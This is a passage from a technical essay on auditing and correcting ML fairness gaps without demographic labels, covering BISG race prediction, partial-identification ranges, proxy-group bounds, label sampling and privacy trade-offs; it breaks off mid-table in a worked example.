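The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which began in health research. Xin and colleagues give its formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where r is a race, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are of race r. P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in that area. The sum in the denominator runs over all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

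Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a borrower's surname are Black and 70% are White. The borrower's neighbourhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 100,000 White people. Multiplying the surname percentages by these rates gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White. Taking the neighbourhood into account therefore raises the probability that the borrower is Black from 30% to 1.2/1.9, or about 63%.

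The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues note that this assumption fails because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names and needs another assumption of the same kind.

American regulators have relied on these predictions. In 2013, the CFPB used a BISG analysis to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loan pricing. Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science". In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would have required life insurers to predict applicants' race with BIFSG every year and test their decisions and premiums for disparities.

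### What the two datasets leave open

Even if every BISG probability were exactly right, the gap would remain uncertain. A probability of 63% means that about 63 of 100 such borrowers are Black, but the bank can't tell from it whether those 63 include most of the people its model refused.

Kallus and colleagues proved that this limit is general. Without further assumptions, the two datasets determine the gap only if the shared information, such as surname and address, perfectly predicts either people's race or their outcomes. Otherwise, a range of gaps fits the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow the range to a single value. Finding that range is called partial identification.

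The range is easiest to derive for one cell, a set of people with the same surname and area. Suppose a cell has 100 people, and the model approves 60 and refuses 40. If a group makes up 30 of the 100, all 30 could be among the approved or all 30 among the refused, so the group's approval rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

If the group makes up 90 of the 100, at most 40 of its members can be among the refused, so the model must have approved at least 50 of them. It cannot have approved more than 60. The group's approval rate is therefore between 50/90 and 60/90, or about 56% and 67%. In general, if a is the share of the cell that the model approves and p is the group's share of the cell, the group's approval rate lies between

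max(0, a + p − 1)/p and min(a, p)/p.

The gap is much less certain than the larger group's rate, because the model could have approved or refused all of the other 10 people. The larger group's rate is 44 points below theirs if the model approved all 10, and 67 points above if it refused them all.

Error rates have the same problem. Suppose that of the 100 people, 50 repaid and had been approved, 10 repaid but had been refused, and 40 defaulted. If the 10 refused repayers are all outside the group of 90, the group's false negative rate is zero. If the 10 people outside the group are instead all approved repayers, the group has 40 approved and 10 refused repayers, and its false negative rate is 20%.

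To find the range for the whole population, the bank adds up the smallest and largest possible counts across cells. In the invented example, the model approved 2,800 of 4,000 borrowers, including 400 of the 800 in group B. Suppose the borrowers live in two areas whose racial make-up the bank knows from the census:

| | Borrowers | In group B | Approved | Fewest approvals in B | Most approvals in B |
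|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 520 | 220 | 520 |
| Area 2 | 3,000 | 100 | 2,280 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 4,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 220 | 620 |

Group B's approval rate could be anywhere from 27.5% to 77.5%. Group A receives the remaining approvals, so its rate is 80.6% when B's is lowest and 68.1% when B's is highest. The true gap is 25 points in A's favour, but the data fit any gap from 53 points in A's favour to 9 points in B's. The bank therefore can't tell which group its model favours, even though address predicts race unusually well here.

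The calculation also assumes that the census percentages hold for the bank's borrowers. People who take out loans may differ from their neighbours, which would add further error.

### Assumptions that would settle the gap

The gap becomes measurable if members of different groups in the same cell have the same outcomes on average. The bank could then apply each area's approval rate to everyone who lives there. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption indefensible in practice, because credit scores and income can differ by race even among people with the same surname and address. The bank cannot test the assumption with the two datasets, because neither records both race and outcomes.

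Xin and colleagues describe a method called BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are known. This assumption would fail if, for example, surnames reflected differences in wealth among people of the same race in the same area.

If the second dataset held every feature the vendor's model uses, the client could use query access to run the model on those people and compare approval rates by race directly. The client still couldn't measure the gap in error rates, because the dataset wouldn't record who repays.

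### Ranges for mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues calculated these ranges for a sample of 14,903 American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, made by White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. The data include self-reported race, so the researchers could hide it and then compare the ranges with the true values. The public records omit surnames, so they could not test BISG and instead predicted race from county, income, or both.

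Every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but all were so wide that they also contained zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. They are probably this wide because a county's overall approval rate can leave a small group's rate undetermined. If lenders approve 80% of a county's applications, for example, any group that files no more than 20% of them could have an approval rate anywhere from 0 to 100%.

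The researchers then assumed that people with similar incomes and the same outcome have similar probabilities of belonging to each race. With income as the only clue to race, this was enough to conclude that White applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same. The size of that gap remained unclear, as did whether White applicants were approved more or less often than Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

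The ranges were much more informative for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between patients. The researchers built a model that recommended a high or low dose for 4,891 patients whose best dose doctors had already found. They measured the true positive rate, the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one. They used variants of two genes, the patients' current medications, or both as clues to race.

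The genetic data alone established that the model's true positive rate was lower for Asian patients than for White patients. Adding medication data showed that this gap was substantial. In every version, it remained unclear whether the rate was higher for White or Black patients.

The genes worked well because they are strongly related both to race and to the dose a patient needs. A surname and address may predict race fairly well but predict repayment much less accurately, so the bank should expect ranges closer to the mortgage results.

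### How single estimates go wrong

Auditors usually report one number instead of a range, and they commonly calculate it in one of two ways. Thresholding assigns a person to a group if their predicted probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, and drops people who don't reach the cut-off for any group. Weighting gives someone with a 63% probability of being Black a weight of 0.63 in the Black group.

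*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how thresholding fails in two invented towns. Each town has a rich neighbourhood and a poor one, with 100 people in each. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one. In the first town, a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. In the second, it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% respectively in the poor one.

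The table gives the true gaps, the thresholding results, and the corresponding weighted estimates and ranges. It also includes the bank's two areas. A positive number means a gap in favour of the advantaged group, which is group A for the bank.

| Gap in approval rates, in points | True gap | Thresholding at 0.5 | Weighting | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 40 | 100 | 40 | exactly 40 |
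| Second town | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| The bank | 25 | 24 | 19 | −9 to 53 |

In the first town, neighbourhood perfectly predicts approval, so the data determine the gap. Thresholding is still off by 60 points, because it counts the 30 disadvantaged people in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and the 30 advantaged people in the poor neighbourhood as disadvantaged. In the second town, both methods overstate the gap. For the bank, thresholding is almost right, but only because two errors happen to cancel, which the bank could not know.

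Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications with self-reported race, using the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract to predict race. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. It identified mainly Black applicants in mostly Black tracts, who had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere. The same was true of Hispanic applicants.

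As the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants left unclassified rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the estimates generally overstated the gap by more. But Chen and colleagues warn that 0.5 is not necessarily the right choice, because the smaller error there came from opposing biases that may not offset each other in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap.

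Weighting understated the gaps. It depends on the assumption that neighbours have the same approval rate whatever their race, but most people lived in tracts where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. In these data, the true gap for Black and Hispanic applicants therefore lay between the two estimates. An auditor could not count on that elsewhere, since both methods overstated the gap in the second town.

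### Voters and car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues tested predicted race in the kind of regression that insurance regulators have proposed. North Carolina's voter file lists names and self-reported race. The researchers took 1,851,858 registered voters with driving licences in 100 ZIP codes and gave each the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. They compared premiums by self-reported race and by the most likely race according to BIFSG.

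| Average monthly premium above White voters' | Self-reported race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Using predicted race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% and understated it for Asian voters by 14%. To isolate one cause of these errors, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, then compared the predicted groups (middle column).

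BIFSG labelled 379,681 voters as Black, of whom 73.9% were Black and 21.6% were White. If everyone paid the average for their true race, this group would pay an average of $2.08 more than White voters do. The group labelled White included 140,072 Black voters, so its average would also be too high, by $0.37. The estimated gap between Black and White voters would therefore be $1.71, well below the true gap of $2.66.

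The actual estimate was $3.42 because the labelling errors were not random. BIFSG labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black, and tends to assign people to the largest group where they live. The labelling errors varied with a ZIP code's racial make-up, and were related to premiums even after accounting for that make-up and local income, poverty and unemployment. As in the mortgage data, a prediction based partly on address mixes the effect of race with that of location.

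Even after controlling for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimates of the gap for Black voters still differed, at $1.74 using self-reported race and $2.27 using predicted race. For Asian voters, the two estimates were both about $1.18.

The design probably exaggerates the role of place. Everyone of the same age group and sex in a ZIP code had the same premium, so racial differences could arise only from location, age and sex. In real loan files, race may also be related to outcomes even among neighbours, which could make the estimate too high or too low. The study measured differences in price, but a gap in error rates calculated from the same labels would have the same weaknesses.

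### A more accurate proxy may not help

A natural response is to look for a better predictor of group membership. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, found that accuracy is a poor guide. They trained a model to predict income on the Adult data and measured the difference in its true positive rate between men and women, which was 11.5 points. They then estimated this difference using several predictors of gender:

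| Predictor of gender | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 points |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 points |

The least accurate predictor in the table gave the best estimate. It used only marital status, occupation and family relationship.

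One reason is that the measured gap depends on how the group predictor's mistakes are divided between the groups, as well as on how many it makes. Suppose there are 100 repayers, 50 in each group, and a predictor puts 20 of them in the wrong group. If it mislabels a random 10 from each group, each predicted group is 20% wrong, and a true gap of 20 points appears as 12. If it mislabels a random 20 from one group, one predicted group is entirely right, the other is 29% wrong, and the gap appears as 14. Both predictors are 80% accurate, but the second gives a better estimate. Awasthi and colleagues proved that in some cases the best predictor distributes its errors as unevenly as possible. Their proof assumes that mistakes about group are unrelated to the model's decisions among people with the same group and correct answer. The North Carolina results cast doubt on that assumption for predictions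 based on address.

### What an audit should report

An auditor with incomplete labels can at least publish enough for readers to judge the result. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) proposes a nine-item standard. Under it, auditors would give a baseline for every rate they publish, list the corrections they considered, and report effects on combined groups such as Black women as well as on race and sex separately.

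Tomar tested the need for these items with simulated audits on American census data. Each audit compared five options, including ordinary training without a correction, and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the group labels from the corrections changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, so the changes seen with hidden labels may be ordinary noise rather than an effect of the missing labels. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the rerun also drew different samples of people.

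The result also depends on which corrections are counted. Setting separate thresholds to equalise error rates often narrowed the gap for race or sex, but in 94.2% of those cases it also widened a gap between combined groups or lowered accuracy for the worst-served combined group. Only 1.7% of the cases met the audit's main selection rule, which required accuracy within one point of the uncorrected model. Among these, the rate of either side effect was 61.7%, not clearly different from the 55.0% found by rerunning the uncorrected model.

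Tomar hid labels only from the corrections and used the true ones to calculate gaps and choose between methods, so these results do not mean that auditors can measure gaps without labels. Auditors who rely on predicted race could take a comparable precaution by publishing both the range of gaps that fits the data and the estimates at several cut-offs.

### What a small sample of real labels buys

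The surest way to narrow the range of possible error gaps is to record the race or gender of some people whose outcomes are already known. Awasthi and colleagues argue that researchers should focus on making good use of small amounts of such data.

Suppose both groups have error rates near 10%, and the client wants to know the gap to within 3 points with 95% confidence. With n people from each group, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9/n. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.03 gives

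n = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 770.

The client therefore needs about 770 people per group. If one group is 5% of the population, finding 770 of its members by random sampling takes about 15,400 people. That sample would also include more than 14,000 people from the other group, enough to estimate their error rate to within half a percentage point. The estimate for the smaller group can then be less precise, so a total sample of about 8,100 people is enough.

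| Margin of error for the gap | People per group, equal samples | Random sample to find that many in a 5% group | Random sample that achieves the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 280 | 5,500 | 2,900 |
| ±3 points | 770 | 15,400 | 8,100 |
| ±1 point | 6,900 | 138,000 | 73,000 |

A gap in false negative rates depends only on borrowers who repaid. In group B, 62.5% of borrowers repaid, so finding 770 repayers would take about 1,230 borrowers, more than the 800 the bank has.

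Large gaps need far fewer labels. Suppose the bank learned which group each of 400 randomly chosen borrowers belonged to. About 320 would be from group A and 80 from group B, so the bank could estimate the 25-point gap in approval rates to within about 12 points, or between 13 and 37 points. The range inferred from addresses was −9 to 53 points, and data on a million borrowers would not have narrowed it. The same 400 people would include about 240 borrowers from group A and 50 from group B who repaid, enough to estimate the 21-point gap in false negative rates to within about 12 or 13 points.

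Predicted race can make this sampling more efficient. The bank could approach more borrowers whose surname and address suggest that they belong to the smaller group, then weight each person to correct for the higher chance of selection. Because the prediction only affects whom the bank approaches, its mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Awasthi and colleagues developed a method that uses a predictor of group membership to choose whom to label, and report that it gave accurate estimates with significantly fewer labels than other approaches.

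The bank might not need to hold the labels itself. Xin and colleagues point to British government work on data intermediaries, trusted third parties that could link demographic records to a company's decisions without telling the company which group anyone belongs to.

These figures hold only if everyone the bank asks answers. Suppose 40 of the 400 decline, of whom the model had approved 28 and rejected 12, and the other 360 show the true gap of 25 points. The bank knows the outcomes of the 40 but not their groups. If the 28 were all in group B and the 12 all in group A, the gap among the 400 would be 8 points. If the groups were reversed, it would be 34 points. So even when only 10% decline to answer, the missing labels can add as much uncertainty as the sampling error.

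## Correcting with predicted group membership

Predicted race gives a poor estimate of the bank's error gap, but the bank could still use it to correct the model. It would predict each borrower's group from surname, address or other features, then run a correction as if the predictions were true.

In the two areas described earlier, 700 of the 1,000 borrowers in Area 1 belong to group B, as do 100 of the 3,000 in Area 2. Suppose the bank treats everyone in Area 1 as a member of B and everyone in Area 2 as a member of A. The bank is then wrong about 400 people, or 10%. Suppose also that in both areas the model scores group B 0.24 too low and group A 0.06 too high. The average residual is −0.15 in Area 1 and 0.05 in Area 2, so the correction adds 0.15 to every score in Area 1 and subtracts 0.05 from every score in Area 2.

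| | People | Average residual before | Average residual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, Area 1 | 700 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Group B, Area 2 | 100 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Group A, Area 1 | 300 | +0.06 | +0.21 |
| Group A, Area 2 | 2,900 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| All of group B | 800 | −0.24 | −0.115 |
| All of group A | 3,200 | +0.06 | +0.03 |

The correction halves the bias against group B as a whole. But it makes the bias worse for the 100 members of B in Area 2, and it leaves the 300 members of A in Area 1 with scores that are far too high.

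### A bound on the remaining bias

The bank could not draw up this table because it does not know who belongs to B. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall et al., 2025) shows that the bank can still calculate an upper limit on the bias. The paper assumes that a client like the bank has features and correct answers, while a second party has features and group labels. The second party supplies a proxy for each group and reports how often the proxy is wrong.

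Let g equal 1 for true members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let ĝ be the proxy's version. Let err be the share of the whole population that the proxy misclassifies, and MSE the model's mean squared residual. Then

|E[g · (f − y)]| ≤ |E[ĝ · (f − y)]| + min(err, √(MSE · err)).

The two averages can differ only because of people whom the proxy misclassifies. Each of them contributes at most the size of their residual, which is never more than 1, so the difference is at most err. If the model is accurate, large residuals are rare, and the misclassified people cannot all have them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a second bound, √(MSE · err), which is smaller than err when MSE is below err. The same bound applies to multicalibration, with calibration errors in place of the averages.

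In the bank's case, err is 0.10 and the violation on the proxy group is 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.0375. If MSE is 0.08, the last term is √0.008, or 0.089, and the bound is 0.127. The true violation is 0.2 × 0.24, or 0.048. The correction reduces the proxy violation to zero and MSE to 0.0725, which lowers the bound to 0.085. The true violation falls to 0.023. The remaining bound comes from the proxy's errors, which the client cannot reduce.

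The bound holds even when the proxy's mistakes are not random, which is its main advantage over most other results on predicted groups. But it requires an error rate that is accurate for the client's own population, and a rate calculated from census data may not be accurate for people who apply for loans.

### Three experiments

Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on three datasets that record the true groups, so they could confirm that the true errors stayed below it. Two datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey for California, and the third, CheXpert, is a sample of 127,118 chest X-rays. For each, they hid one or more attributes from the model, trained proxies for the groups, and corrected the model for multicalibration on the predicted groups. The table gives the certified level for decision-tree models, which is the upper bound on the multicalibration error across all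 the groups.

| Dataset | Prediction | Hidden attribute | Certified level before | Certified level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance among people on low incomes | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | about 0.42 | 0.13 |

The decision trees were badly calibrated before correction. On CheXpert, a logistic regression and a neural network trained on the whole images had certified levels of 0.11 and 0.12 without any correction, better than the corrected tree. Their calibration error on the proxy groups was only about 0.03, so correcting them added almost nothing. The same was true of the logistic regressions and random forests on the survey data. Every model in the study was multiaccurate from the start, so the experiments do not show that correcting for multiaccuracy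 on predicted groups helps. Hansen and colleagues likewise found that multicalibration mostly helps poorly calibrated models.

Some of the proxies were unusually good. In the insurance data, the features included whether a person had given birth in the past year. Only women aged 15 to 50 get that survey question, so either answer reveals that the person is a woman. A loan file is unlikely to contain such a clear clue to race.

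### What the bound guarantees to a small group

Like the tolerance in multiaccuracy, the certified levels are averages over the whole population, so they are weak guarantees for small groups. A group that makes up 3% of the population cannot have a violation above 0.03, even if the model is as wrong as possible about every member, so a certified level of 0.13 does not protect it.

The client has to divide the bound by a group's share of the population to find what it guarantees to that group's members. Futami and Ishida report one of their calibration measures this way. Bharti and colleagues give the proxy errors but not the shares, so the shares below are hypothetical. The last column assumes that the correction has removed all error on the proxy group and uses err as the remaining term.

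| Group | Proxy error | Supposed share | Possible average error within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, CheXpert | 0.027 | 40% | 0.07 |
| Black women, ACSPublicCoverage | 0.005 | 3% | 0.17 |
| White women, ACSIncome | 0.122 | 30% | 0.41 |
| Black women, ACSIncome | 0.027 | 3% | 0.90 |

A proxy error of 0.027 gives a useful guarantee for women in the X-ray data but may give almost none for Black women in the income data. If Black women make up 2.7% of the sample, a proxy that never identified anyone as a Black woman would have the same error rate. A guarantee of 0.1 within a group that makes up 3% of the population would require a proxy that misclassifies at most 0.3% of the population, unless the model was extremely accurate.

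This is a worst case, and a correction may do much better than its guarantee, as it did for group B. But the client would need real group labels to check whether it had.

### Equalising error rates with imperfect labels

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when Hardt and colleagues' correction for equalised odds is fitted using inaccurate group labels. They proved that the correction does not widen the gap in either error rate if two conditions hold. Among people with the same true group and the same correct answer, mistakes in the labels must be unrelated to the model's decisions. For each correct answer, the mislabelling rates in the two groups must total no more than 100%, and neither rate may be 100%. If either condition fails, the correction can widen the gap.

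Random mislabelling makes the groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects too little. If it made a 21-point gap look like 8 points, the correction would close roughly 8 points and leave 13. This partial correction would usually also reduce accuracy less than a full one.

In a test on 1,885 people, the researchers predicted gender from neuroticism and agreeableness scores and were wrong about 40% of the time. The model being corrected predicted whether someone had used a particular drug in the past decade. For amphetamines, the gap between men and women fell after correction from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. For cannabis, it rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points among non-users, which the researchers attribute to small samples. They also tried mislabelling group membership only for people the model was wrong about. On the Adult income data, even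 a moderate amount of this mislabelling greatly increased the gap. Predicting group membership from addresses could cause similar trouble, because the mistakes can be related to outcomes.

The method still requires each new applicant's true group when it makes a decision. An employer who meets applicants might have that information, but the bank does not. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) also uses a predicted group at that stage, so it applies to the bank. The predictor's errors then cause unfairness, though calibrating the predictors first gave fairer results.

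A more cautious approach is to satisfy the fairness requirement for every grouping the true labels might produce. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, bound how far a model can violate the requirement without this precaution. If a proxy assigns the right number of people to a group but misses a fraction γ of its true members, a model that meets the requirement on the predicted group can violate it on the true group by up to γ. In the hypothetical 3% group, a proxy error of 0.027 would mean missing 45% of the members. The true group's approval rate could then differ from the overall rate by 45 points, even if the predicted group's rate matched it.

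The paper offers two methods that avoid this:

- Distributionally robust optimisation needs only an upper limit on the mislabelling rate in each group. It trains the model to meet the requirement for every population within that distance of the predicted group.
- Soft group assignment needs a second dataset with both true and predicted groups. It considers every way of dividing people among the true groups that fits both datasets, much as Kallus and colleagues do when they calculate a range for the gap.

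The researchers tested both methods on the Adult data, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, grouped by education. They randomly gave between 10% and 50% of people the wrong group label. On average, both methods met the fairness requirements for the true groups at every noise level, while a model trained on the noisy labels alone violated them by more as the noise increased. The robust methods made more prediction errors, and the number of extra errors grew with the noise. Soft assignment was more accurate because it uses more detailed information. Both methods retrain the model, so a client with black-box access would have to ask the vendor to use them.

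### Proxies built for the purpose

A proxy can be useful even if it is wrong about individuals. In the bank's example, the model is wrong about 160 of the 800 people in group B, an error rate of 20%. A proxy that gives each borrower a number between 0 and 1 would yield the same rate if its values added up to 160 over the model's 400 wrong decisions and to 800 over all borrowers.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, train proxies to have this property for every model a client might consider. One algorithm adjusts the proxy while another searches for the model whose mistakes the proxy describes worst. This applies multiaccuracy to the prediction of group membership instead of repayment. Whoever trains the proxy needs group labels, data from the same population, and examples of the outcomes the client wants to predict.

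The proof that a perfect proxy exists assumes that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same features. This holds if the features fully determine the outcome, as they nearly do when people can judge the outcome by looking at a photograph. It would fail in lending if two people with identical files had different chances of repaying because of circumstances related to race.

In *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation*, Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues (2023) build their proxies without group labels. But they have to assume that clusters of similar people match demographic groups, and they tested this assumption only for gender in the Adult data.

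Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, argue that three inaccurate proxies are enough for a client if each is better than guessing and their mistakes are independent within each group. The client can then work out the proxies' accuracy from how often they agree, without any true labels.

In a simple case, the two groups are the same size and every proxy is right with the same probability q. Two proxies then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so if they agree 58% of the time, q is 0.7. If their mistakes are random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1, which is 0.4 here, so a measured gap of 8 points means a true gap of 20. A third proxy is necessary when the group sizes and accuracies are unknown.

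If the proxies make the same mistakes, the calculation goes wrong. Suppose they are still right 70% of the time but agree 80% of the time, because all of them rely on surnames. The client would then estimate q at 0.89 and the gap at about 10 points, half its true size.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS reoffending data, using three programs that predict race from names and are right 69% of the time on average. Across seven models, using the predicted race directly misestimated the difference in predictions between groups by 41% to 51% of its true size. The better version of their correction reduced this error to between 11% and 31%. The remaining error is unsurprising, because all three programs use names and are therefore unlikely to be independent.

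They also used the method to retrain a model that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. The disparity between men and women was 0.058 with noisy gender labels, 0.021 with true labels, and between 0.015 and 0.045 with their correction, depending on how they represented the faces. The correction also gave slightly higher accuracy than the noisy labels. But they had added the label noise themselves, at random, so the setting suited the method.

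### Six methods tested with inferred groups

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) compares six common corrections as the accuracy of the inferred group varies. It uses race as the attribute in the COMPAS data, and gender in the Taiwanese credit-card data and in tweets by 736 politicians. The fairness measure is the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions, with the lower rate divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. It does not measure error gaps.

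When group inference was 75% accurate, all six methods made results fairer on all three datasets, with little change in the models' accuracy. For the politicians, the best method raised the ratio from 0.52 to 0.73 with inferred gender and to 0.94 with true gender. The paper recommends using inferred groups only when the inference is at least 75% accurate.

That threshold is less reassuring for the bank. In the COMPAS and credit-card tests, the researchers chose whom to mislabel at random, sometimes at different rates for the two groups. They did not test errors that depend on the outcome, which did the most damage in Awasthi and colleagues' tests. All the attributes had only two values, and a proxy can have high overall accuracy while misidentifying most of a small group. Of the six methods, only setting group thresholds works entirely on a closed model's outputs, and it was one of the two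 most sensitive to errors in the group labels.

### The privacy objection

Inferring people's race without their consent can defeat their decision not to disclose it. Some people withhold it because they fear discrimination, and a company that predicts it anyway creates the kind of record they wanted to avoid. The record may also be wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues add a criticism from social science that treating race as a fixed attribute of a person ignores the institutions and relationships that give it meaning. Guessing race from a surname and an address is an extreme example of this.

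Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that proxies can compromise privacy and reinforce discrimination, but argue that models often learn sensitive attributes indirectly, so refusing to use proxies can leave the resulting harm in place. Their own X-ray experiment supports the claim about indirect learning, since a network predicted patients' sex wrongly in only 2.7% of cases. They would use proxies only to assess and promote fairness, and only after discussion with policymakers and others affected.

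That restriction is easier to follow when measuring a gap than when correcting one. After an audit, the bank could delete its predictions and keep only the totals. To apply a correction based on predicted race, it would have to predict the race of every new applicant and change the score accordingly.

Zhu and colleagues reply that weak proxies reveal less about each person. If added noise makes a prediction wrong 40% of the time, seeing the prediction changes the odds of a person's group by a factor of at most 1.5. However, their method needs three independent proxies. When all three agree, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4, which turns an even chance into 77%. The bank could also make a better prediction from the surname and address, which the noise doesn't change.

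Multiaccuracy Boost avoids explicit guesses about race. A proxy is a function of recorded features, so if the auditor's class of tests includes it, a model that passes every test is nearly unbiased on that proxy group. Nobody has to identify the group or label anyone as a member. However, the search is larger and requires data on more people. By the formula used earlier, with α at 0.1, checking all combinations of four features takes about 1,500 people, compared with about 260 for 14 predicted groups. Without a named proxy and its error rate, the client also cannot calculate Bharti and colleagues' bound.

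The bank could instead ask people for their group and protect their answers. In *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) consider data in which most people's answers go through a random process before anyone stores them. It flips each answer with a known probability, which is 27% at a common privacy setting. More noise made an ordinary bias correction less effective, so their method uses a small share of unaltered answers, 20% in the main experiments, to help correct the rest. Because the flips are random, they are unrelated to the model's decisions, whereas errors in predicting group from an address are often related to them. People also know that the bank is collecting this information, though those who distrust it can still decline to answer.

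## Errors that cannot be corrected without group labels

Predicted groups and feature-based audits can help only where recorded features differ between groups. Suppose a college has 100 new students with identical records. Eighty belong to group A and will all complete their programmes, so their correct answer is 1. The other 20 belong to group B and will all drop out, so theirs is 0. The college doesn't know who belongs to which group.

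A score of 0.8 for every student matches the share who complete. The residual, score minus outcome, is −0.2 for each member of A and 0.8 for each member of B. Any test based on features takes the same value c for all 100 students, so the audit average is c × (0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8), which is zero. The score passes every such test, whether for multiaccuracy or multicalibration. But with a threshold of one half, the model predicts success for everyone, which is right for all of group A and wrong for all of group B, so advisers contact none of the 20 students who need help.

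No function of the features can fix this, because it would give all 100 students the same prediction. Predicting failure for everyone would reverse the two error rates. If the model instead predicts success at random with probability p, the error rate is 1 − p in group A and p in group B, so the two always add up to 100%. Worst-group accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%. A coin toss reaches that limit, but it raises the total number of mistakes from 20 to 50 on average. With group labels, the college could predict all 100 outcomes correctly.

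Kim and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives no useful bound on group B's error rate here. The feature-based test closest to the ideal test for group B is zero for everyone, so τ is 0.2 and the bound is 2 × 0.2/0.2, or 200%.

A new feature would help only if it separated the groups well enough. The table covers the case where the feature indicates the correct group equally often for members of A and B, and the model is recalibrated to use it.

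| New feature is right for | Score if it points to A | Score if it points to B | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

A feature that is right 70% of the time changes the scores but none of the decisions. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would then bring both groups' error rates to 30%, but would increase total mistakes from 20 to 30. Without group labels, the college would see the ten extra mistakes but not that the error rates were now equal.

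Real data usually contain some information about group membership. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) tested how well a linear model could predict race and sex from the other features and the correct answer. It predicted race correctly 90% of the time on the Adult income data, 94% on a law school dataset and 61% on the COMPAS reoffending data. For sex, the figures were 84%, 58% and 78%. The 90% for race on Adult may mean little, since about 90% of the people in Kim and colleagues' version of that dataset were White. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot promise any improvement if the features and answers contain no information about group membership.

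### Two worlds that fit the same data

Even when features differ between groups, a client may be unable to tell which ones to distrust. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) call a feature invariant if it has the same relationship to the correct answer in every group, and spurious if that relationship varies. They prove that data without group labels are not enough, by themselves, to tell invariant features from spurious ones.

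Their example has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer. Both features match the answer for 63.75% of people, only the first for 11.25%, only the second for 21.25%, and neither for 3.75%. Overall, the first feature matches 75% of the time and the second 85%. Two different worlds, each with two equally large groups, produce exactly these figures:

| Share of people whose feature matches the answer | First feature, group 1 | First feature, group 2 | Second feature, group 1 | Second feature, group 2 |
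|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: the second feature is spurious | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
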